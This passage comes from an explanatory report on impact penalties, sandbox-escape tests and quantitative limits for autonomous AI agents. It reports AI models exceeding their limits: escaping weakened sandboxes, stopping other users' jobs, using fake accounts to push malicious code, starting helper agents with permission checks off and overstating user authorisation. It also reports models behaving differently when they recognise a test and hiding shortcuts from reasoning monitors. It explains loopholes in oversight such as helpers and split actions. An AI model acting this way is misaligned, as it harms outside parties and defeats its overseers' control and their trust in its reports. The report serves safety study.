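| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

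On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage, but the agent did somewhat worse at its task. On boards with spawners, the sushi problem recurred on a larger scale. Without a penalty, the agent left the yellow patterns essentially alone, since its yellow score was close to the roughly 10% that random variation alone produces. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it destroyed almost all of them, because new cells counted as changes from the starting state, and with a weight of 1.5 it hardly did anything.

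A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in the same game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single extra goal that was not designed to mean anything. A neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number, and the goal was to make that number large.

When creating patterns on boards with spawners, this agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On boards without spawners, it caused 28% of the side effects on easy boards and 63% on crowded ones, where it also earned less reward than the ordinary agent. When removing patterns, it prevented only about a quarter of the damage, and the simple penalty for any change did better. Turner and colleagues measured these results on the boards the agents had trained on. Their method still reduced side effects in a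 separate test that used a new board for every game.

Some findings remain unexplained. The researchers had expected that adding more extra goals would help, as it had in the grid worlds, but the agent did worse with four or eight than with one. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Most of these measures treat all change as bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI controller receives a penalty for each tonne of waste. If one reaction released ten tonnes of oxygen and another released one tonne of poison for the same output, the controller would choose the poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the poison still incurs the smaller penalty as long as the plant runs. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from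 the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

A designer can answer this objection by measuring only the changes people care about, or by giving the agent extra goals that depend on them, such as keeping the river clean. But somebody then has to list what matters, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel argue that making this list is still easier than teaching an AI the whole of human values, because people who disagree about whether an action is good may still agree that it is a big change. Where they disagree even about that, the agent can use the highest estimate, which makes it too cautious but not dangerous. The argument is plausible for invading a country but weaker for the chemical plant, where whether a tonne of gas matters depends on which gas it is.

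A low-impact agent could also be useless, because people usually want an agent to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein would exempt the intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. Its baseline is a world in which someone picked a stock at random and it happened to do best, a 1 in 1,000 chance. The AI may make that outcome likely, but the rest of the world must look as it would have after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that in a related version, which exempts the AI's message itself, the message can still be dangerous.

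### Choosing the weight

The mathematics does not determine the weight *β*. The obvious way to set it is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, with no safe value in between.

Suppose an agent scores each method by its value minus its impact multiplied by a weight, and scores doing nothing as 0. A careless method is worth 50 points and has an impact of 2 units, while a careful method is worth 45 and has an impact of 1. Any weight between 5 and 45 makes the agent choose the careful method. But if the careful method is slow and worth only 20, the careless method scores highest at any weight below 25, and doing nothing scores highest at any weight above 25. No weight then makes the agent choose the careful method, though a fixed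 budget of 1 unit of impact does.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers can think of the weight as a way of expressing such a limit. The example shows that the two are not always interchangeable, and that stating the limit directly, as the rules for spacecraft do, can be safer. But someone still has to decide how much impact to allow.

Choosing the weight is harder than published results can suggest. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score that included the side effects. A designer who could score side effects that well in the real world would have little need for a general penalty.

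### Helpers and small steps

Attainable utility preservation measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong found, in which the agent builds a second agent that has no penalty or persuades a person to act for it. If the helper works independently, its power doesn't count as the first agent's power. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of billions of quantities, closes this loophole because it counts changes no matter who makes them.

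An agent can also get around a limit by splitting an action into small parts. If a rule forbids any single action with a penalty above 0.1, the agent can take 20 actions with penalties of 0.05 each. Adding up the penalties over the whole task solves this for one agent, but not for a thousand agents that each have their own limit. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but cautioned that this patched one problem without proving there were no others. Satellite fleets have the same problem, and the remedy there would be a single limit on the fleet's combined impact.

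Another weakness is that the agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so it can lower the penalty by making its predictions worse. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem. An auditor would need a separate measurement of what had changed, just as they would when checking an operator's own reports.

### When the agent cannot see everything

In all the experiments so far, the agent or its designer had a good view of the world. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that needing such a view confines impact measures to simple environments, because nobody can observe the full state of the internet or an economy. He would limit the agent's actions instead. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100 before a person has to intervene.

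An auditor could check such a limit against a log of actions. But a count of actions is a poor measure of harm, since driving forward is harmless on ordinary Martian ground and risky in a special region. Osogami assumes that each action is harmless by itself in normal conditions. That is hard to guarantee for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent with incomplete information. The agent compares its beliefs before and after an action, averaging over the states it considers possible. If it believes a vase is 90% likely to be whole before the action and 60% likely afterwards, the penalty for that vase is 0.3. An agent that does not detect the damage would receive no penalty for it.

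Nayebi ranks low impact above the task and below three other aims: waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher aim. Nobody has to guess *β*, but the agent must give up any amount of useful work to avoid even a small measured impact.

He proves that, in a one-round game with an off switch, the best strategy for such an agent is always to wait for the person, tell the truth and keep its impact as low as possible. A further theorem covers many rounds and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its aims almost correctly. Both results concern mathematical models. The agent's highest-ranked aim is also to wait for a person, which suits an office assistant better than a machine that is out of contact.

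Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has altered will ever break the rules. An efficient check is possible, however, if it covers only a limited number of steps. This is a reason to approve remote machines for a fixed period and then check them again.

### A penalty for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this kind of penalty to agents built on language models. The method replaces the goals in attainable utility preservation with scores from several reviewers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest value after subtracting *β* times the penalty.

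The method adjusts *β* automatically. After each action, it learns the loss *ℓ*, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and sets

new *β* = old *β* + *η* × (*ℓ* − *α*),

where *α* is the rate of harm the operator will accept and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which keeps the rate near 1 in 20.

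Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the average loss is at most

*α* + (1 + (*β*\* − *β*₀)/*η*)/*n*,

where *β*₀ is the starting weight and *β*\* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If *β*₀ is 0 and *β*\* is 1, the rate after 300 actions can exceed the target by at most 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires the default action to be harmless and the reviewers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

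In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote quick, moderate and thorough patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten reviewers, each a separate run of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing four random files from the project. The quick patch served as the default.

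| How the patch was chosen | Sabotaged patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The accepted rates stay close to the targets, so the adjustment works. But the added safety reduced the number of problems solved. With a target of 5%, the method solved about half as many problems as the thorough patches did and only 2.3 percentage points more than the quick ones. This may be partly because the penalty counts differences in both directions, so it also applies to a patch that the reviewers rate much better than the default.

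The second test used text adventure games where agents can lie, steal or harm people. In one game, unconstrained agents committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agents earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the agents earned 39.5 points.

These experiments go well beyond grid worlds, because the agents handled real code and long texts. But the penalty now measures how differently the reviewers score two proposals rather than how much the world changes, so a flaw that no reviewer notices adds nothing to it. The method also requires information afterwards about whether each action was harmful. The researchers knew which patches contained a flaw because they had ordered the sabotage, and in the games another run of an AI model counted the violations. The operator of a real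 agent may not find out whether an action was harmful until months later, if at all.

Overman and Bayati extend the proof to late reports. If harm is reported up to *D* actions late, the limit on the average loss over *n* actions rises by *D*/*n*. For an agent that takes 300 actions and receives the report on each one 100 actions later, that adds 33 percentage points, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Over 10,000 actions, the same delay adds only one point. The method therefore suits frequent small harms that people discover reasonably soon. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, such as contaminating an icy moon, because even one would be too many.

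## Testing current AI agents for side effects

Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained a flaw because they had ordered the sabotage themselves. Developers who want to know how often an agent exceeds its task similarly set up a situation in which it could cause a side effect, then record what it does. Several such tests produced results in 2026, and in some of them the agents affected real people and computers.

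### Sandboxes with a way out

An AI agent often works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Like a keep-out zone, a sandbox sets a boundary, but the agent has to stay inside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what an agent does when its sandbox has a gap it could escape through. The company now runs this test, Siren, on new Claude models before release.

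Testers place the agent in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and give it a routine software task. Something that would make the job easier, such as a file or a credential (a password or digital key), sits just outside the sandbox. The instructions never allow the agent to leave, but they may mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems, according to a Chinese report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

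The testers record separately whether the agent reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether that use went beyond any reasonable reading of the task, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. In a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios, the company measured how often agents used material from outside a weakened sandbox. Both tests covered Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that organisations must apply for access to Mythos, while Fable, a version with stricter safeguards, is broadly available.

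| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Use of outside material in the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 5.1% |

The range in the last three rows covers all the newest models together. In 1,800 scenarios, chance alone could move a result of 3.1% by about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the test can't show whether Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 behaves better. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found.

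The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models reached outside the sandbox. When testers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, the models became 68% to 96% less likely to do so. One rule was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models.

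Much of the reaching outside may therefore come from a poor specification. An agent told that it has full authority over a machine could reasonably try every access route it finds there. Misaligned use is harder to excuse this way because it includes only actions that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

Testers also gave the agents a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and added a check on each command before it ran. With these measures and the six rules, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. According to 杨, Anthropic stresses that such measures don't replace repairing the sandbox.

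### Tasks an agent cannot finish

An agent is also likely to exceed its limits when it can't finish a task within them. OpenAI built a test of this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers give the agent a difficult or impossible task and record whether it goes beyond its permitted targets. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases and Astra in none, with both models tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products.

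A test that finds no violations doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that exceeds its limits 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 independent cases.

An agent can also stay within its limits but write a misleading report. Suppose a user asks for a summary of ten files and one is missing. If the agent summarises the other nine without mentioning the gap, it damages nothing, but the user will wrongly believe the summary covers all ten. When an agent works out of contact, the operator may see only its report.

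Testers learn more if they score an agent's honesty separately from its actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports separate test results for each. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when instructed to state something it knew to be false, and it judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than other recent Claude models. A combined score could have hidden the second result.

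### Damage outside the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an incident in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that was running on a server and no longer produced useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

This is the problem of the box and the vase in a real workplace. The agent did what the researcher asked, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether the evaluation had ended. An auditor would have needed lists of the jobs running before and after the agent acted. Comparing them would have made it easy to check the specification "no other job may stop."

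Other incidents affected people who had no connection with the work. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

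Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic had recorded everything the models did and still had trouble finding all the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

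Anthropic had far more transcripts than people could read, unlike an inspector of a seabed mine, who has too few records. So it needed one of its own models to judge the transcripts, and a model built in much the same way as the agent could overlook the same things.

Monitoring of ordinary work has found much lower rates of misconduct than the tests did. Anthropic also reports that when its own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitors caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off, a practical case of the helper loophole in formal penalties. The model did these things to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model).

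The same model committed misaligned use in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one scenario can involve many completions and monitors count only what they catch. But much of the gap probably arises because Siren offers an opportunity for misuse in every scenario, and ordinary work seldom does. The rate to expect at work is roughly

*f* = *t* × *m*,

where *t* is the share of tasks that offer such an opportunity and *m* is the share of those in which the agent misuses it. If one task in a thousand offers an opportunity, a model with Mythos 5.1's result would misuse 127 of them in a million tasks. A model at 1.6% would misuse 16. Siren measures *m* and leaves *t* unknown. O’Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox, so *t* may grow even while *m* falls.

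### When the agent recognises the test

A language model may infer from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in actual use, the test understates the risk. Swabbing for bacterial spores and tracking dead satellites by radar don't have this problem, because observation changes neither the spores nor the satellites' orbits.

Such recognition appears to be growing. According to the news site Transformer, the possibility of a test came up much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognize tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

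A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, and Anthropic tried to measure when it does. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

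If an agent sometimes suspects that it is being tested, the same overall score can fit very different rates of misbehaviour at work. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 cases and misbehaves in 20. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the best estimate of its rate of misbehaviour at work is 2%. If suspicion suppresses all misbehaviour, the 20 bad cases all come from the 40 in which the agent suspected nothing, so an agent that never suspected a test at work would misbehave 50% of the time.

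A perfect score on the thousand cases would provide roughly as much evidence about how an agent behaves when it does not suspect a test as a perfect score on 40 cases, because it would suspect a test in all the others. An agent that misbehaved in 7% of unsuspecting cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. Testers could report results for the two groups separately, but the cases in which the agent suspects nothing may also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

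An agent's awareness of being tested can also make a test overstate the risk, because an agent that thinks nothing around it is real may take actions it would avoid elsewhere. This may partly explain the four incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. The intrusions still matter to the owners of the systems Claude entered, and they suggest that an agent in the field may also cause harm by mistaking real work for a test.

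Researchers disagree about how much of the recent improvement is genuine. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but differ over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that the model recognised the tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer.

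A high rate of misbehaviour is informative even when the model identifies the situation as a possible test. A model that misuses credentials in that case can and will do so in at least some conditions. A low rate needs support from other evidence, such as monitoring of real work.

### Penalising what the model writes

Much of that monitoring relies on the text a model writes as it reasons about what to do next. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of Astra's work inside the company, including this reasoning. The reasoning can reveal that a model is about to take an improper shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. It is useful only as long as it matches what the model is doing.

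Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Training could further weaken the correspondence between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions an improper shortcut. Before the training, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards it takes 80 and mentions 40. The total has fallen by only a fifth, but an overseer who relies on the reasoning sees a fall of more than half, from 90 to 40. The number of shortcuts the overseer misses has risen from 10 to 40.

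The number of shortcuts a model openly discusses is a reasonable proxy for the number it takes, until training directly penalizes that count. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. A spore count is less prone to this problem because heating a spacecraft to kill spores also kills most other organisms. But it would be just as misleading if engineers cleaned only the spots they knew a technician would swab.

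The same concern applies to tests such as Siren. According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think that training about boundaries may have contributed to the better results, though they have not fully explained the improvement. The lower rates should carry over to real work if the training taught models to respect limits in general, but some of the improvement may be confined to similar situations if the exercises closely resembled the test. SafeLife avoided this doubt by keeping its measure of side effects out of the training. An outside auditor could do the same by using scenarios the developer has never seen.

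### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what their developers intended. The report resembles the assurance cases that COSPAR suggests for missions to icy worlds. Its argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. The report acknowledges, as one limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

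METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the company's account of its evidence against the underlying logs. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

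METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as its capabilities increase, even if nothing else changes, so this conclusion may not hold for later models.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

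Later in the autumn, METR obtained much wider access, including extensive private data, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

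This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Anyone with tracking data could confirm that Dish's satellite had stopped at 122 kilometres, but other researchers can't repeat METR's reasoning without the evidence Anthropic removed.

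## A worked set of limits for an AI agent out of contact

Outsiders can check an AI agent more easily if its limits are quantities they can measure themselves. Suppose an AI agent spends 30 days directing 20 underwater vehicles that collect nodules. It runs on a computer in a surface buoy, sends orders to the vehicles by sound, and connects to its operators by satellite during one short window a day. Each vehicle disturbs 100 square metres of seabed per hour of collecting. The mission and its figures are illustrative, but the limits follow methods that regulators and engineers already use for spacecraft, satellites and mines.

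| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Default category | A vehicle may touch the seabed only where a survey before the mission found no protected habitat |
| Keep-out zones | No vehicle may enter a closed zone, and each turns back 430 metres before the boundary |
| Fleet-wide budget | At most a 1% chance that any vehicle enters a closed zone during the mission, and at most 1 square kilometre of seabed disturbed |
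| Warning and stop | Each vehicle sends a warning when its counter shows 40,000 square metres disturbed and stops collecting at 45,000 |
| Lost contact | The operators' permission to collect expires at the next window; a vehicle without a new one moves to its own holding point |
| End of mission | Every vehicle surfaces by day 30 with a working beacon, with at most a 10% chance that any stays behind |
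| Records | A sealed recorder on each vehicle stores its position, area disturbed, orders and software version |
| Independent monitor | A separate unit with its own position sensor can make the vehicle surface, and the agent cannot switch it off |

### How the limits fit together

The default category puts the burden of proof on the operator, as COSPAR does for icy worlds. The vehicles must leave an unsurveyed patch of seabed alone even if nobody has shown that it is valuable.

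The survey has to come first because the vehicles can't send pictures while they work. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a research fleet whose sound link carries 30 bytes every 4 seconds. On such a link, 20 vehicles taking turns could each send one message every 80 seconds at best. Together they could send 648,000 bytes a day, less than a one-megabyte photograph.

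The agent therefore can't steer each vehicle from moment to moment. Each vehicle has to store the zone boundaries, its area allowance and its permission to collect in ordinary software that the agent can't change. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026), by three researchers at a NATO maritime research centre, proposes a similar division. Conventional software would control the vehicles and run the missions, and language models would be used for tasks such as diagnosing faults and helping to adjust plans.

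Twenty vehicles working for 30 days make 600 vehicle-days. To keep the fleet's chance of entering a closed zone to 1%, each vehicle-day may carry a chance of at most

0.01 / 600 ≈ 1 in 60,000.

The turning distance has to keep the risk of crossing within that figure. Suppose each vehicle approaches a boundary once a day, and its position estimate has a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, turning back 430 metres early leaves about a 1 in 120,000 chance that the vehicle has already crossed. That uses half the allowance, and the other half has to cover everything else, including software faults. A wider margin doesn't help if the vehicle fails to turn back.

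The area budget is easier to enforce because each vehicle can have its own 50,000-square-metre share. Its counter may read up to 10% too low, so the vehicle stops at a reading of 45,000. The warning at 40,000 comes about 50 hours of collecting earlier, which gives the operators two contact windows to respond. Separate shares need no communication between vehicles, but a broken vehicle's share goes unused unless the operators reassign it.

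If contact fails just after a window, a vehicle can disturb 2,400 square metres before its permission expires (24 hours at 100 square metres an hour), and the fleet can disturb 48,000. If permission lasted three days, the fleet could disturb 144,000 square metres, about a seventh of its budget. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. One of the vehicles would disturb about one square metre in that time.

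A vehicle can still do harmless work after its permission to collect expires. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) describes a glider that surfaces, reports by satellite and receives its next plan. Each plan covers about a day, while a dive lasts hours, so the glider can continue without new orders. The collecting vehicles could likewise keep taking photographs. A satellite outage would cut contact with all 20 vehicles at once, so each needs a separate holding point to avoid collisions.

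The end-of-mission rule works like a fleet-wide limit on dead satellites. If the fleet is allowed a 10% chance of leaving at least one vehicle behind, each vehicle is allowed a 0.5% chance, so recovery must succeed 99.5% of the time. A timer that doesn't depend on the agent's computer can release a weight on day 30 so that the vehicle rises.

Each vehicle can report its position, the area it has disturbed and its distance from the nearest boundary in one 30-byte message. Auditors can read the full record only after the vehicle is recovered, so if the vehicle is lost, the record is lost too. They would also need photographs of the seabed from before and after the work to check the reported area, because the area counter is part of the operator's equipment.

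### Why testing alone is not enough

The operator could try to prove the zone limit by running the fleet and counting entries. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the number of tests needed when none of them fails:

*N* = −ln(*α*) / *p*,

where *p* is the permitted chance of failure per test and *α* is the accepted chance of approving a system that breaks the limit. For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is about 3. The operator would need about 180,000 vehicle-days without an entry, or 300 complete missions. Run one after another, these would take nearly 25 years. A single entry would raise the requirement to about 285,000 vehicle-days.

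Car makers have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, replies that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to existing confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. That prior confidence also needs evidence, which is easier to find for a short program that checks coordinates than for a learned model.

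Developers may also be able to forecast rare failures from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the outcome of up to a thousand times as many queries. If the method worked equally well for vehicles, 180 vehicle-days would be enough. But it requires a probability for each situation. A developer can estimate this for a language model by repeating the same query, whereas a vehicle at sea rarely meets the same situation twice, so its operator would have to rely on a simulator.

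The independent monitor reduces the required testing more, because a vehicle then enters a closed zone only if the agent sends it there and the monitor fails to react. If the two fail independently, each can fail once in 245 vehicle-days and both will fail together only about once in 60,000 (245 × 245). With the correction that Gottschalk and colleagues recommend for testing two parts, the operator would need about 900 failure-free vehicle-days for each, or 45 days of work by the fleet.

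### When copies fail together

That saving depends on the agent and the monitor failing independently. If both ran the same model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small open model, they failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. Both failed on 36.3% of all missions, whereas independent failures would have coincided on 14.6%. Using a different model for the second agent made the failures less correlated, but choosing one from a different company brought no clear further reduction.

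Separately built models also make some of the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data and designs and still found a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. If the agent and monitor had that correlation and each failed once in 245 vehicle-days, they would fail together about once in 400 vehicle-days. The fleet would then average more than one entry per mission.

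The evidence a monitor receives can also mislead it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together when they all use the same faulty data. If the monitor took the vehicle's position from the navigation system, any error in the coordinates would affect both the monitor and the agent. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor and a simple fixed rule.

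Even then, a small shared weakness matters. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) models some fraction of failures as having a common cause that makes every component fail at once. If 1% of the agent's and monitor's failures had such a cause, the two would fail together about once in 17,500 vehicle-days, more than three times the permitted rate.

Adding more monitors and letting them vote doesn't necessarily solve this. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard statements from chemical records. On substances with several statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. A majority vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected against the worst model but didn't clearly beat the best. The vote counter can fail too, and adding models can't reduce the system's failure rate below the counter's own.

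The 1 in 60,000 figure holds even if the vehicles' failures are linked, because the chance that at least one vehicle enters a zone can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. But if the vehicles fail together, one bad plan may send all 20 into a closed zone. Under the 1% budget, that counts the same as a single vehicle entering, so a regulator might also limit how many vehicles may work near a boundary at once.

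Evidence from testing is more vulnerable. Running 6,000 identical vehicles in the same calm water for 30 days would produce 180,000 vehicle-days, but every vehicle might miss the same rare kind of terrain. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers tests linked in ways that make a clean record likely even when the true failure rate is too high. In an experiment with forecasting questions, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

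A faulty update can make every copy fail at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that adding vehicles to a fleet does not reduce this risk, and suggests dividing the fleet into separate groups and using different models. The operator could update two vehicles and wait several days before updating the rest. But the paper also finds that agents running different models can still create a shared risk by responding to one another. For example, if one vehicle wrongly reports a rich patch of nodules inside a closed zone, the agent may send others there.

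### An agent left running in a company's systems

Suppose a company lets a software agent tidy its customer database every night while nobody is watching. The restricted areas from the underwater mission carry over well, because the company can list the folders and accounts the agent may use and refuse it credentials for everything else. Unlike a boundary at sea, a digital one isn't subject to position error, but it may have gaps.

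Actions are easier to make reversible here than on the seabed. The agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and save emails as drafts for a person to send. The company can restore a database from a copy, but it can't take back a payment or an email that a customer has read. Actions that can't be undone should wait for approval.

The company can also cap the total number of records the agent changes, for example at 1,000 a night. If nobody answers a warning, the agent should finish or undo its current change before it stops, since a half-updated database may be worse than either the old version or the new one. At the end of the job, the company should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any helper programs it started, much as satellite operators remove stored energy at the end of a mission.

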